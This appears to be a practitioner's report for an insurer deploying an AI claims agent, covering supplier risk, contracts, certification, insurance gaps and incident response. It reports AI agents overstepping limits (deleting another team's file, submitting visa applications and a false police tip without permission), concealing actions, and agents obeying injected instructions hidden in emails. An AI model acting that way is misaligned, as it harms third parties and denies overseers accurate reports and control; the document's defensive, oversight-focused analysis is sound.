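Outside tests of the newest models are easier to find. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using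 and didn't report it.

The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same family can also differ. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a buyer needs to know which model a product uses, not just that it is "powered by Gemini 4".

This matters to an insurer because an agent under pressure to clear a backlog might close claims without resolving them. Prompt injection matters more, so the insurer should look first at Gray Swan's separate benchmark for it.

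Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. It rates models, whereas the insurer adds its own instructions, tools and payment rule to the model it runs. A good score is a reason to shortlist a model, but not to raise the €1,470 limit.

Tests of finished products are rarer and less encouraging. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that only 11% of the 100 agents in AIRQ's review, all already in use, withstood a single hostile document. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed. The claims agent reads documents from strangers all day, so the insurer should run its own version of that test on any agent it plans to buy.

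### Reading vendor directories

Directories can help the insurer find suppliers to question. OWASP's *Resources Library* offers three directories of security products, one each for language-model applications, agents and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The agent directory groups products by the stage of work at which a team would use them, so a buyer can see, for example, that it has three products for testing an agent before launch and none for monitoring it afterwards.

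Vendors have an interest in how such a directory divides the market. OWASP's project has commercial sponsors, and at least five of the 11 people listed in the expert review group of OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* work for companies that sell security products, including Cisco, Microsoft and Zenity. The entries may still be accurate, but a listing doesn't show that a product was tested, and a good product may be missing because its maker is small or never applied.

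The insurer should check a directory's date and find out how companies get into it. The current OWASP editions date from the second quarter of 2026, which is old for products that change monthly. The insurer could then test two products from the directory and one from outside it with the same hostile emails and payment requests. OWASP also publishes evaluation criteria for buyers of red-teaming services, and these are more useful at this stage than another list of suppliers.

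### An AI bill of materials

On the morning of the LiteLLM attack, a security team needed to know within minutes whether any of its systems contained version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8. An AI bill of materials is meant to answer that. The register lists the claims agent's main suppliers, and the bill of materials adds everything underneath them. Part of the claims agent's might look like this:

| Component | Version | Who maintains it | How the insurer gets it |
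|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Dated version from the contract | Model vendor | Over the internet |
| Agent framework | Exact version and checksum | Open-source project | Public registry |
| LiteLLM | Exact version and checksum | LiteLLM's developers | Installed by the framework |
| Attachment reader (MCP server) | Exact version and checksum | Volunteer | The insurer's saved copy |
| Policy records | Date of last structural change | Insurer | Internal database |

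The third row matters most because nobody at the insurer chose that package. The bill of materials has to record exactly which version is running. An entry such as "LiteLLM 1.80 or later" would have been accurate before, during and after the attack, so it would not have helped the insurer tell whether it was affected.

OWASP's free AIBOM Generator produces these lists. The insurer can also ask suppliers for theirs, though it can't easily verify what runs on someone else's servers. Once somebody else has found a problem in a component, a bill of materials makes it quicker to find where that component is used, but it doesn't show that a component is safe.

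### Contract terms, and vendors that won't negotiate

The insurer's contract with the model vendor should cover the events that would otherwise take it by surprise. DORA already prescribes some terms for financial firms. A large vendor may refuse to change its standard contract for a medium-sized insurer, so each term needs a fallback:

| Term | What to ask for | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
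| Model changes | 30 days' notice and the right to stay on the old version meanwhile | Choose a dated version if the vendor offers one; test the agent every day |
| Logs | Export in a documented format, including requests and tool calls | Record every request and reply on the insurer's side |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours, before the vendor's own investigation ends | Follow the vendor's status page and public vulnerability records |
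| Audit | Yearly outside test reports, and permission to attack the insurer's own agent | Read published reports; test a copy of the agent within the vendor's rules |
| Liability | Compensation for losses the vendor causes, with a cap that fits the risk | Lower the payment limits until the insurer can bear the loss |

The daily test can partly make up for the lack of notice about updates. Each morning, the insurer would run 50 past claims through a copy of the agent that can't pay anyone, and compare the decisions with earlier ones. If an unannounced update changed the outcome of 5% of claims, the test would have a 92% chance of including at least one affected claim. Models vary a little from run to run, so the insurer would first have to measure the normal variation. An update made at noon would go unnoticed until the next day, which is one more reason for the payment limits.

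Those limits also make a poor liability clause easier to accept. Suppose the insurer pays the vendor €60,000 a year and the vendor caps compensation at one year's fees. Under the original €2,000 limit, a fault lasting six hours could have cost €200,000, and the insurer would have borne at least €140,000 of it. If automatic payments stop at €25,000 an hour, the loss from a fault caught within that hour is below the cap, but the loss from a leak of customer data might exceed it. The vendor may also deny that it caused the loss, for instance if an attacker's email misled the model, so the contract should state who bears that risk.

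Smaller customers have other ways to get better terms and answers from vendors. Vendors that sell to banks may already have a standard addendum for financial firms, and a small insurer can ask for that more easily than for its own terms. It can also buy the model through a cloud company whose contract it has already negotiated, or ask its trade association to put the same questions to vendors on behalf of all members. Business plans often have better terms than the personal accounts that staff sign up for.

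Sometimes the insurer should limit the product to lower-risk tasks. A vendor that offers neither fixed versions nor logs could still supply a tool for drafting letters that a clerk reads before sending. If the insurer uses the product for payments anyway, the head of claims should record in the register which terms the vendor refused and what the insurer did instead.

### The volunteer's server

None of this contract advice works on the volunteer. Suppose the volunteer's server extracts text from the photos and invoices that customers attach to their emails. The insurer has four choices:

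| Choice | What the insurer does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Takes over a copy of the code and maintains it | An engineer must find and fix flaws, perhaps one day a month |
| Replace | Buys or writes another tool | The new supplier needs the same checks |
| Isolate | Runs the code where it can't reach the internet or any password | The server can still return false text |
| Fund | Pays the volunteer for maintenance and warnings | One person can still fall ill, quit or lose an access key |

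Isolation should come first because it is quick and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. The server only needs to receive a file and return text, so the insurer can run a pinned copy on its own machine and block every other connection. A hidden line of code like the one in postmark-mcp then couldn't send the data anywhere. The server could still change a €400 invoice to €1,400, but the payment rule caps each claim, and staff who check a sample of paid claims against the original invoices would eventually notice.

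The same approach would be weaker for a tool that has to connect to outside systems, such as one that books repairs. The insurer could restrict the tool to the garage chain's address, but could not block all its outside connections.

Once the server is isolated, the choice among the other options is less urgent. Funding the volunteer is a good option if they are willing, and €5,000 a year might buy prompt fixes, notice of changes and a second person with access. The insurer should get legal advice first, because a paid support contract might end the volunteer's likely exemption from the Cyber Resilience Act. If the volunteer isn't interested, the insurer could adopt the code, provided an engineer understands it and the licence allows it.

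If a company replaced the volunteer, the insurer could hold it to a contract. The software wouldn't necessarily be safer, since a company maintained LiteLLM and attackers still got in. OWASP's guide to using third-party MCP servers covers deploying and managing these servers, whoever maintains them.

### Planning the exit

A supplier can go bankrupt, raise its prices, retire a model or suffer an attack that makes its product unsafe to use. Before signing a contract, the insurer should decide how it would carry on without that supplier.

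If the insurer's backup platform uses the same model as its main one, a single outage could stop both. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that only nine explicitly let customers choose among model providers. The backup should therefore use a different maker's model. The insurer should also run the backup on a few hundred past claims once a year, because instructions written for one model may work badly on another.

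The last resort is to have people do the work. At ten minutes each, 400 claims a day would take 67 hours, which would need more than eight clerks on eight-hour shifts. The three clerks who normally review referred cases could handle 144 a day, so the backlog would grow by 256 claims a day and reach 1,280 after five days. The exit plan should name the staff who would help and say which claims come first, such as those from people who can't get to work without their car.

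The insurer also needs to keep its instructions, payment rules, test claims and logs in files it controls. When it leaves a supplier, it should revoke every key the supplier held, get written confirmation that the supplier has deleted customers' data, and update the register. It must keep the payment records for as long as Part 500 requires, so before the old account closes, it should export them and check that the exported files open.

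## Using certification and insurance

When the motor insurer asks a supplier whether an outsider has tested its agent, the supplier may send a certificate. That is a good answer if the assessor tested the agent, but many certificates concern something else, such as how the supplier controls its staff's access to servers. The motor insurer can also buy insurance against its own agent's mistakes from other insurance companies, called underwriters here, but their policies may not cover the mistakes it worries about most.

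### What three kinds of assurance cover

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor from a certification body reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to check that the organisation carries out the planning, audits and management reviews in the standard. The auditor doesn't have to attack the organisation's agents, but LRQA, a certification company, offers attack tests, including prompt injection, that produce evidence for the audit. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that ANAB accredited the following May.

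A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on the controls behind a service. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report covers whether those controls worked over several months and lists the exceptions the auditor found, so it is much more useful to a buyer. A supplier could still get a clean Type 2 report while its agent obeyed instructions hidden in emails. KPMG says forthcoming changes to the criteria should cover AI.

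AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2, Type 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | The controls behind a service | An agent's safeguards and the policies around it |
| Assessor | Certification body | Accounting firm | An auditor for the controls; AIUC for the technical tests |
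| Who oversees the assessor | Accreditation body | AICPA, partly through reviews by other accountants | AIUC |
| Frequency | Full audit every three years, with a smaller one each year between | Usually yearly | Yearly audit; tests at least every three months |
| Does anyone attack the system? | Not required | Not required, though a supplier may offer test results as evidence | Yes |

Of the three, only AIUC-1 requires someone to try an attack like the email with the white text.

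### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC submitted the July 15, 2026 release of its standard to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists 53 numbered requirements, two of which AIUC has retired. The remaining 51 fall into six groups:

| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's data access according to its task |
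| Security | 10 | Test resistance to attacks such as prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent outputs outside the agent's purpose |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent using tools without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person to approve each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the system for cyberattacks |

Each requirement comes with more detailed controls, some of them optional. To restrict unsafe use of tools, for example, a company should approve the tools in advance, check each request, cap transactions and keep logs, but human approval of sensitive actions is optional. AIUC also makes some requirements optional, including the one on letting users pause or stop the agent. Certification therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent asks permission before sending money or that users can stop it.

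AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund. The company produces the tool settings, the transaction limits and the record of tool calls. An outside tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions beyond its purpose. The motor insurer's own list of payment requests serves much the same function, but an outsider would be less likely to avoid the awkward cases.

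Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. They cover hostile inputs, harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's purpose, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), tool calls, and any other risks that matter to the customer. Under the last requirement, an insurance company might ask for tests with forged repair invoices.

Schellman, the first accredited auditor, estimates that the whole assessment takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. The first step is to choose which agents to assess, typically those with the most freedom or the most sensitive data. AIUC's team then looks for gaps in the company's safeguards before the audit. An accredited auditor assesses the controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Other auditors have since joined the scheme. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers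 the audit of operational controls, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November.

### Who has the certificate, and what the public can see

The companies with certified agents mostly sell software to other businesses. They include Intercom, which makes customer-service agents, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. UiPath, an automation company, followed in early 2026. In May, Fieldguide (2026) announced that its audit agents had been certified, and in August KPMG (2026) announced the same for aIQ Capture, a platform it had built itself. BlackLine, which sells finance software, was certified in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

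The number of tests varies. KPMG reports more than 900, *UiPath secures landmark AIUC-1 certification for AI agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports more than 2,000 scenarios, and *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* (Insurtech Insights) reports more than 5,000 simulations. A buyer can't tell from these totals how many attacks succeeded. An agent that failed 50 of 5,000 tests would be safer against those attacks than one that failed 20 of 900, but only if the tests were equally hard. The motor insurer should ask which tests the agent failed and what the supplier did about those failures.

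On June 30, 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in its public STAR registry could add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries. STAR lists the security controls of cloud and AI suppliers and already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The Alliance is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so its decision to display the mark isn't an independent endorsement.

Customers can use the registry to check quickly that a supplier hasn't invented its certificate, but it may not show much else. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) gives "AIUC-1 v1.0" and a date in February, but doesn't include the agent's name, the model version or the test results. UiPath sells software for building agents, so customers can't tell from this entry whether the certificate covers the agent they plan to use.

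### How AIUC-1 compares with OWASP's list

The crosswalk that the OWASP GenAI Security Project published on May 25 works in both directions, so a certified company can also look up which of the ten agentic risks its controls address. The crosswalk's eight gap areas include agent identity, runtime containment, monitoring of the system's architecture, proof of where components came from, and schema controls, which check that data has the expected structure.

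The July release addresses several of these gaps, but often only with optional controls. AIUC's optional controls include a verifiable identity for each agent, isolation for code that the agent runs, and a check on each tool call before it goes ahead. They also include monitoring tools for changes after approval, which could catch an update that merged the "prepare" and "send" payment commands.

The July text would prompt the motor insurer to cap the claims agent's payments, but it doesn't mention comparing bank accounts. The requirement to vet suppliers covers companies that provide models, so the motor insurer could meet it without examining the volunteer's server. A supplier with both an AIUC-1 certificate and OWASP's crosswalk may still have the same gaps, so the eight areas are a good list of extra questions to ask it.

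### Exclusions and special cover

Most business insurance policies predate agents and neither mention nor exclude them. An underwriter may therefore owe money for an agent's mistake without having charged for the risk, and some have started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wordings for American underwriters, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The American underwriter W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under such a clause, the motor insurer could lose cover for a customer's complaint about a badly handled claim because an agent had drafted one letter. The insurer should check for new exclusions whenever it renews its policies, particularly those for its New York business.

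Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began selling similar cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies need an agreed performance baseline. For example, the insurer and the customer might record that the agent handles 95% of a fixed set of claims correctly, and the policy would pay for certain losses if the figure fell below 85%.

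AIUC combines insurance with its certificate. At launch, it offered policies, backed by other insurers, that covered up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs bought cover for financial loss from hallucinations and for data leakage. The policy applies to agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

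A supplier's liability insurance may not cover a customer's full loss, because it usually pays only what the supplier legally owes. If the motor insurer's contract limits compensation to one year's fees, or €60,000, a supplier with $50 million of cover may still owe the motor insurer no more than that. Insurance does make it more likely that the supplier can pay what it owes, which matters most with a small company that a large claim could bankrupt.

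### What an underwriter will want to know

Underwriters who sell cyber policies usually ask how staff log in, how the company backs up its data and whether it has had earlier incidents. A company that answers inaccurately can lose its cover. In 2022, Travelers asked an American court to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel it. If the motor insurer states that a clerk approves every new bank account, and an engineer later turns that rule off, the company risks losing its cover when it makes a claim.

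Underwriters need to ask extra questions about an agent. AIUC suggested to the FSB that firms measure how many financial actions an agent can take, the maximum value and speed of those actions, how much sensitive data it can reach, and how long staff need to detect and reverse an error. AIUC proposed these measures for monitoring the financial system, but they would be equally useful to an underwriter. The motor insurer already has most of the answers: its agent is limited to €1,470 per claim, €25,000 an hour and one customer's record at a time, and its rehearsals show how long it takes to stop the agent.

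The evidence should include test results and payment logs. AIUC advises against relying on a model's written account of its reasoning, because that account may not match the steps the model took. It prefers records of the agent's inputs, the tools it called, the permissions it used and the outcomes. The payment service already logs most of this.

### Losses that could fall between policies

Suppose the motor insurer has a cyber policy, which pays for the effects of attacks and some technical failures, and a professional liability policy, which pays when other people claim compensation for its mistakes. Wordings differ, but a typical pair might respond like this:

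| Event | Cyber policy | Liability policy |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker makes the agent send out customers' records | Probably pays for the response and legal costs | May exclude data breaches |
| The agent wrongly tells a driver that the policy covers a hire car | Probably nothing, as nobody broke in | Probably pays, unless it excludes AI |
| Policyholders hide instructions in emails to inflate their claims | Doubtful, as the agent used its own login and permissions | Nothing, as the motor insurer lost its own money |
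| A model update makes the agent overpay every claim by €100 | Doubtful, as there was no attack and no outage | Nothing, for the same reason |

The most likely gaps are in the last two rows, which are the payment faults the motor insurer has worked hardest to limit. A crime policy, which covers theft and fraud, might help with the inflated claims. But such policies often cover deception only if a fraudster misled an employee, and an underwriter could argue that software isn't an employee.

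The amount may be too small for any policy to cover. If the motor insurer must bear the first €50,000 of each loss, the policy will pay nothing for a fault that the €25,000 circuit breaker stops.

The steady overpayment is a harder case. After 30 days it would total €1.2 million, made up of 12,000 payments that were each €100 too high. Whether these count as one loss or as 12,000 separate losses depends on one sentence in the policy. The motor insurer could claim €1.15 million if they count as one loss, but nothing if they count separately, because each is far below €50,000.

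The motor insurer should therefore ask its broker for written answers on all four events before renewing its policy. It could then request wording that treats deceiving an agent as deceiving an employee, misuse of an agent's own permissions as an attack, and all losses from one faulty update as one loss. An underwriter may refuse or charge more, but the motor insurer would still know how much money to set aside.

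### The case for certification and insurance

A supplier has little reason to pay for security that its customers can't see. A certificate makes some of that security visible, so a careful supplier can win business with it. It also reduces repeated testing. If 50 customers each wanted to test the same agent by attacking it, the supplier would have to support 50 sets of tests, and small customers couldn't afford to run one. The AICPA and AIUC hope to save more effort with a joint offering they announced in October. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as a review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments, so a buyer could learn about the supplier's general controls and its agent together (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

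Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that companies become disciplined faster when an underwriter puts a price on data leaks and hallucinations than when they are given a framework document. A company has a reason to change a risky agent if it has to pay more to insure it or can't insure it at all. Neely recommends asking suppliers who underwrites their agents and what the policy excludes.

A premium discount has to be large enough to affect the decision, though. Suppose hourly checks through the night cost the motor insurer €120,000 a year and its own insurance policy costs €40,000. Even a free policy wouldn't pay for the checks. A discount might persuade the company to adopt a cheap control, such as a cap on payments, but an expensive one needs a stronger incentive, such as an underwriter's refusal to provide cover without it.

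Underwriters care mainly about losses they would have to pay. If an agent wrongly refuses valid claims and few customers complain, the customers bear the loss, and the premium may not change.

### The applicant pays the assessor

In all three schemes, the company being assessed pays for the assessment and usually chooses the auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC 2's credibility. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has given its peer reviewers guidance on risks in SOC 2 work.

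AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Its team also helps applicants find their gaps before the audit. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser also compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated. Those payments contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

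AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would lose money when agents it certified caused losses. In the podcast *AIUC-1: The First Compliance Framework for AI Agents*, AIUC's Rajiv Dattani and Schellman's Danny argue similarly that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game". This incentive distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Other insurers back its policies. If they bear most of the losses, AIUC has less reason to turn away dangerous agents than a company that pays every claim itself. AIUC has no such incentive when a company buys the certificate without the insurance.

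AIUC told the FSB that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. It also said that certificates should never replace a firm's own judgement, that relying on a few assessors could produce "correlated false confidence", and that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the agent safely.

A certificate's scope can matter more than the assessor's honesty. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data to include. A supplier could therefore certify its simplest agent and display the mark on its home page. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly what the audit covered and to check for ISO/IEC 42001 certification as well. Zeltser also recommends looking at the tests behind the safety and society requirements, which documents alone can sometimes satisfy.

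### A certificate ages when the model changes

An auditor assesses an agent as it is at the time of the audit, but the supplier may replace the model a week later. With tests every three months, a change made at a random time would go untested for about six weeks on average. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

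AIUC recommends that financial firms reassess an agent after any significant change, including to its model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, customers or approval thresholds. The new test can focus on the parts that the change affects. The motor insurer's contract could require the supplier to report any such change and repeat the relevant tests before it takes effect. The insurer's own daily run of 50 past claims would still reveal an unannounced change sooner than any certificate would.

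### Loss data are thin

Underwriters price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but they have few comparable records for AI agents. If an underwriter covers 100 agents for a year and none has a major loss, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3% a year. If a major loss costs €1 million, the fair price could be anywhere from almost nothing to €30,000 per agent a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the underwriter would need about 3,000 agents to go a year without a major loss, and by then many of them would be running different models.

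The losses might also happen at the same time. If each of 100 agents independently had a 1% chance of a €1 million loss in a year, the underwriter would very rarely pay more than €4 million that year. But if all 100 used the same model and one flaw affected them all, the underwriter would owe €100 million. This risk gives underwriters a good reason to exclude AI or set low coverage limits, even for customers with excellent controls.

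Until better data exist, a low premium is weak evidence that an agent is safe. It may reflect a careful assessment, a new insurer trying to win customers, or a long list of exclusions.

### What the motor insurer should pay for

The motor insurer doesn't sell the claims agent, so an AIUC-1 certificate would bring it little business. It would have more reason to get one if it licensed the agent to a smaller rival. ISO/IEC 42001 certification could be worth the cost if corporate customers asked for it or if management needed a deadline to make it hold its reviews. SOC 2 reports are for companies that provide services to others, so the motor insurer should mainly ask its suppliers for theirs.

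A company could get better evidence about an important supplier by sharing the cost of a test with the supplier's other customers. If ten insurance companies each paid €4,000, they could hire a tester for €40,000, choose the attacks themselves and see every result. The supplier would have to agree to the test but wouldn't be paying the tester.

The motor insurer should first seek cover for its largest uninsured risk. The payment limits already keep losses from most sudden faults below €50,000, so it could reasonably bear those itself. A leak of customers' records or a month of unnoticed overpayments could cost far more, so it should focus on getting the policy to cover both events explicitly.

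## Preparing for incidents and reporting them

Insurance may cover part of a loss, but the insured organisation's staff still have to stop the agent, find out what it did, and tell the regulators and customers concerned. Many organisations have well-tested plans for ransomware and stolen passwords. In *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) writes that few have updated them for AI, though this is a practitioner's impression, not a survey result. Hengesbaugh suggests starting from the Coalition for Secure AI's (2026) AI incident response framework, which includes playbooks and separates the duties of companies that provide AI from those of companies that use it.

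### Incidents without an attacker

A typical cyber response plan is written for break-ins, but an agent can do damage without any intruder, as happened in the gym and Replit cases. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, divides the causes of AI incidents into intentional causes, such as poisoned training data, and unintentional causes, such as user error and unauthorised decisions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people, also counts malfunctions and unintended actions as incidents.

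Suppose that at 22:00 on Friday, April 9, 2027, a supplier updates the tool that the claims agent uses to look up policies. The tool starts returning the wrong customer's record, and the agent emails names, phone numbers and bank details to strangers. At 02:00 on Saturday, a customer's complaint reaches the security analyst on duty. By then the agent has handled about 67 claims.

The analyst can't yet tell whether the supplier made a mistake, an attacker tampered with the tool, or the model is at fault. This is why OWASP's advice from the Replit case matters most here. It says safety and security teams should work together, which during an incident means the two teams share one procedure, one phone number and one person in charge.

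Once the agent has stopped, the response can depend on the cause. The fraud team and perhaps the police should handle an attack, while the supplier and the engineers should handle a bad update. Discussing the incident openly helps engineers fix a fault, but it might warn an attacker who can read the company's messages. The person in charge should therefore restrict the details until the team has some idea of the cause.

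*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that recent failures in AI companies' tests came from faulty test environments, and that cybersecurity standards published years ago would have prevented them. If that is right, the insurer can extend its existing security procedure instead of writing a new joint one.

### Who decides what, from the first alert to the restart

Robert Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends that a firm list the agent's credentials, map its data flows, describe how it fails, and draw a decision tree for containing it. The tree should show what staff can isolate without breaking other systems and the consequences of doing nothing.

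The insurer also has to decide in advance who may take each step:

| Step | What the insurer does | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Opens an incident and records when staff noticed it | Security analyst on duty |
| Stop the agent | Suspends its account and halts its software | The analyst or the head of claims, without asking anyone |
| Revoke its access | Cancels its keys to the mailbox, policy records and payment service | Security chief, or the analyst if the chief doesn't answer |
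| Keep the evidence | Copies logs, instructions, stored memory and version numbers | Security chief; nobody may repair or delete anything first |
| Undo its actions | Corrects records, recovers payments and contacts recipients of emails | Head of claims |
| Notify | Tells regulators, customers, suppliers and underwriters | Compliance officer or a named deputy |
| Restart | Tests the repair and lifts the suspension | Head of claims, with the security chief's written agreement |

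The analyst needs the power to stop the agent without approval. If the analyst waited until the head of claims woke at 08:00, the agent would handle another 100 claims and could expose another 100 people. An unnecessary stop would delay the same 100 claims, which clerks could clear in about 17 hours of work. Managers should therefore accept some false alarms, and say so before one happens.

Suspending the agent's account may not end the incident. A token the agent obtained earlier can keep working until it expires, and a sub-agent may still be running. Revoking access is therefore a separate step, and the register has to list every key.

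Engineers should preserve evidence before they repair a fault, because the repair can destroy it. An engineer who reinstalled the lookup tool at 03:00 would fix the fault but might erase the only copy of the faulty version. SANS, a security training company, asks firms whether they could prove that nobody had altered their evidence, or could say only that they had found no sign of tampering. The insurer could prove that its logs were unaltered by sending each entry, as it is written, to a system that the agent's engineers can't edit. SANS also asks what investigators would do if their AI provider refused to process material from the incident. Anyone who plans to use a model to analyse malicious code should test beforehand whether the provider will process it, and have an alternative.

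Staff can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. The head of claims should record which actions staff reversed, which they tried to reverse and which they couldn't, because customers and regulators will want to know.

The pressure to restart will grow quickly. If nobody processed claims by hand, about 917 would be waiting by 09:00 on Monday. The head of claims is responsible for that backlog and may be too willing to accept a quick repair, so the security chief should also have to agree to the restart in writing. Both should see the results of a test that repeats the original fault.

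### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions that its Claude models had taken without permission on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) recounts that one model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department site. The department processed none of them.

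In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

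Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The company could still identify the action in September, so a record of it evidently existed, but nobody noticed the problem in that record for about two months. This was a failure of governance as well as software. Someone should have been responsible for checking, within hours or days, what the models sent to the outside world.

Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, published its account and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was a strong and useful response because it did not depend on predicting which website a model would reach next. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for a tip that ended up as spam, but the outcome depended partly on luck, since a detective might have spent days on the tip.

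The insurer could make the same mistake. Its hourly checks cover payments and would not have caught the misdirected emails. If the lookup fault had gone unnoticed for 60 days, it could have affected 24,000 claims. The head of claims should have someone compare a sample of outgoing emails with the right customer records every day, and have software check every recipient's address against the claim.

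### The ten federal practices

Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

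| Stage | Practice | How the insurer could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit access and make sure staff can stop the agent |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Name decision-makers, define severity levels and rehearse |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Check emails and record changes as well as payments |
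| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Plant a misdirected email and see whether the alert sounds |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Preserve logs, versions and instructions before repairs |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Suspend the agent and cancel its keys |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Repeat the fault against the repaired system |
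| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Contact customers, garages and banks |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Meet legal deadlines, then consider voluntary reports |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Warn other users of a faulty tool |

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight, even if they affect nobody outside the organisation. They treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed it, so the email with the white text would primarily be a cybersecurity incident. The lookup fault may fit neither definition well, since the agent followed its instructions but used the wrong record. The insurer should therefore stop the agent before categorising the incident, and never use the categories to decide whether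 to respond.

They also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Hoefer argues that near-misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing. The insurer could extend the idea to attacks by counting each payment that its payment service holds because of a suspicious bank account. If the count rose from two a month to ten, the head of claims would have a reason to act before any money was lost.

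The agencies recommend clear criteria for severity, drills, and a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. They also want company leaders to be more closely involved in pausing or restarting work, and to hear about the risks first (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The same advice applies to the insurer, except that the night analyst should be able to stop the agent without finding an executive first. An executive should still approve the restart. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play about a failing AI system, and an exercise of that length would be enough to check whether the compliance officer's deputy can log in to the regulator's reporting site.

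The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. The companies have more data than people can read. The insurer has a smaller problem, because a person can check a useful sample of 400 claims a day.

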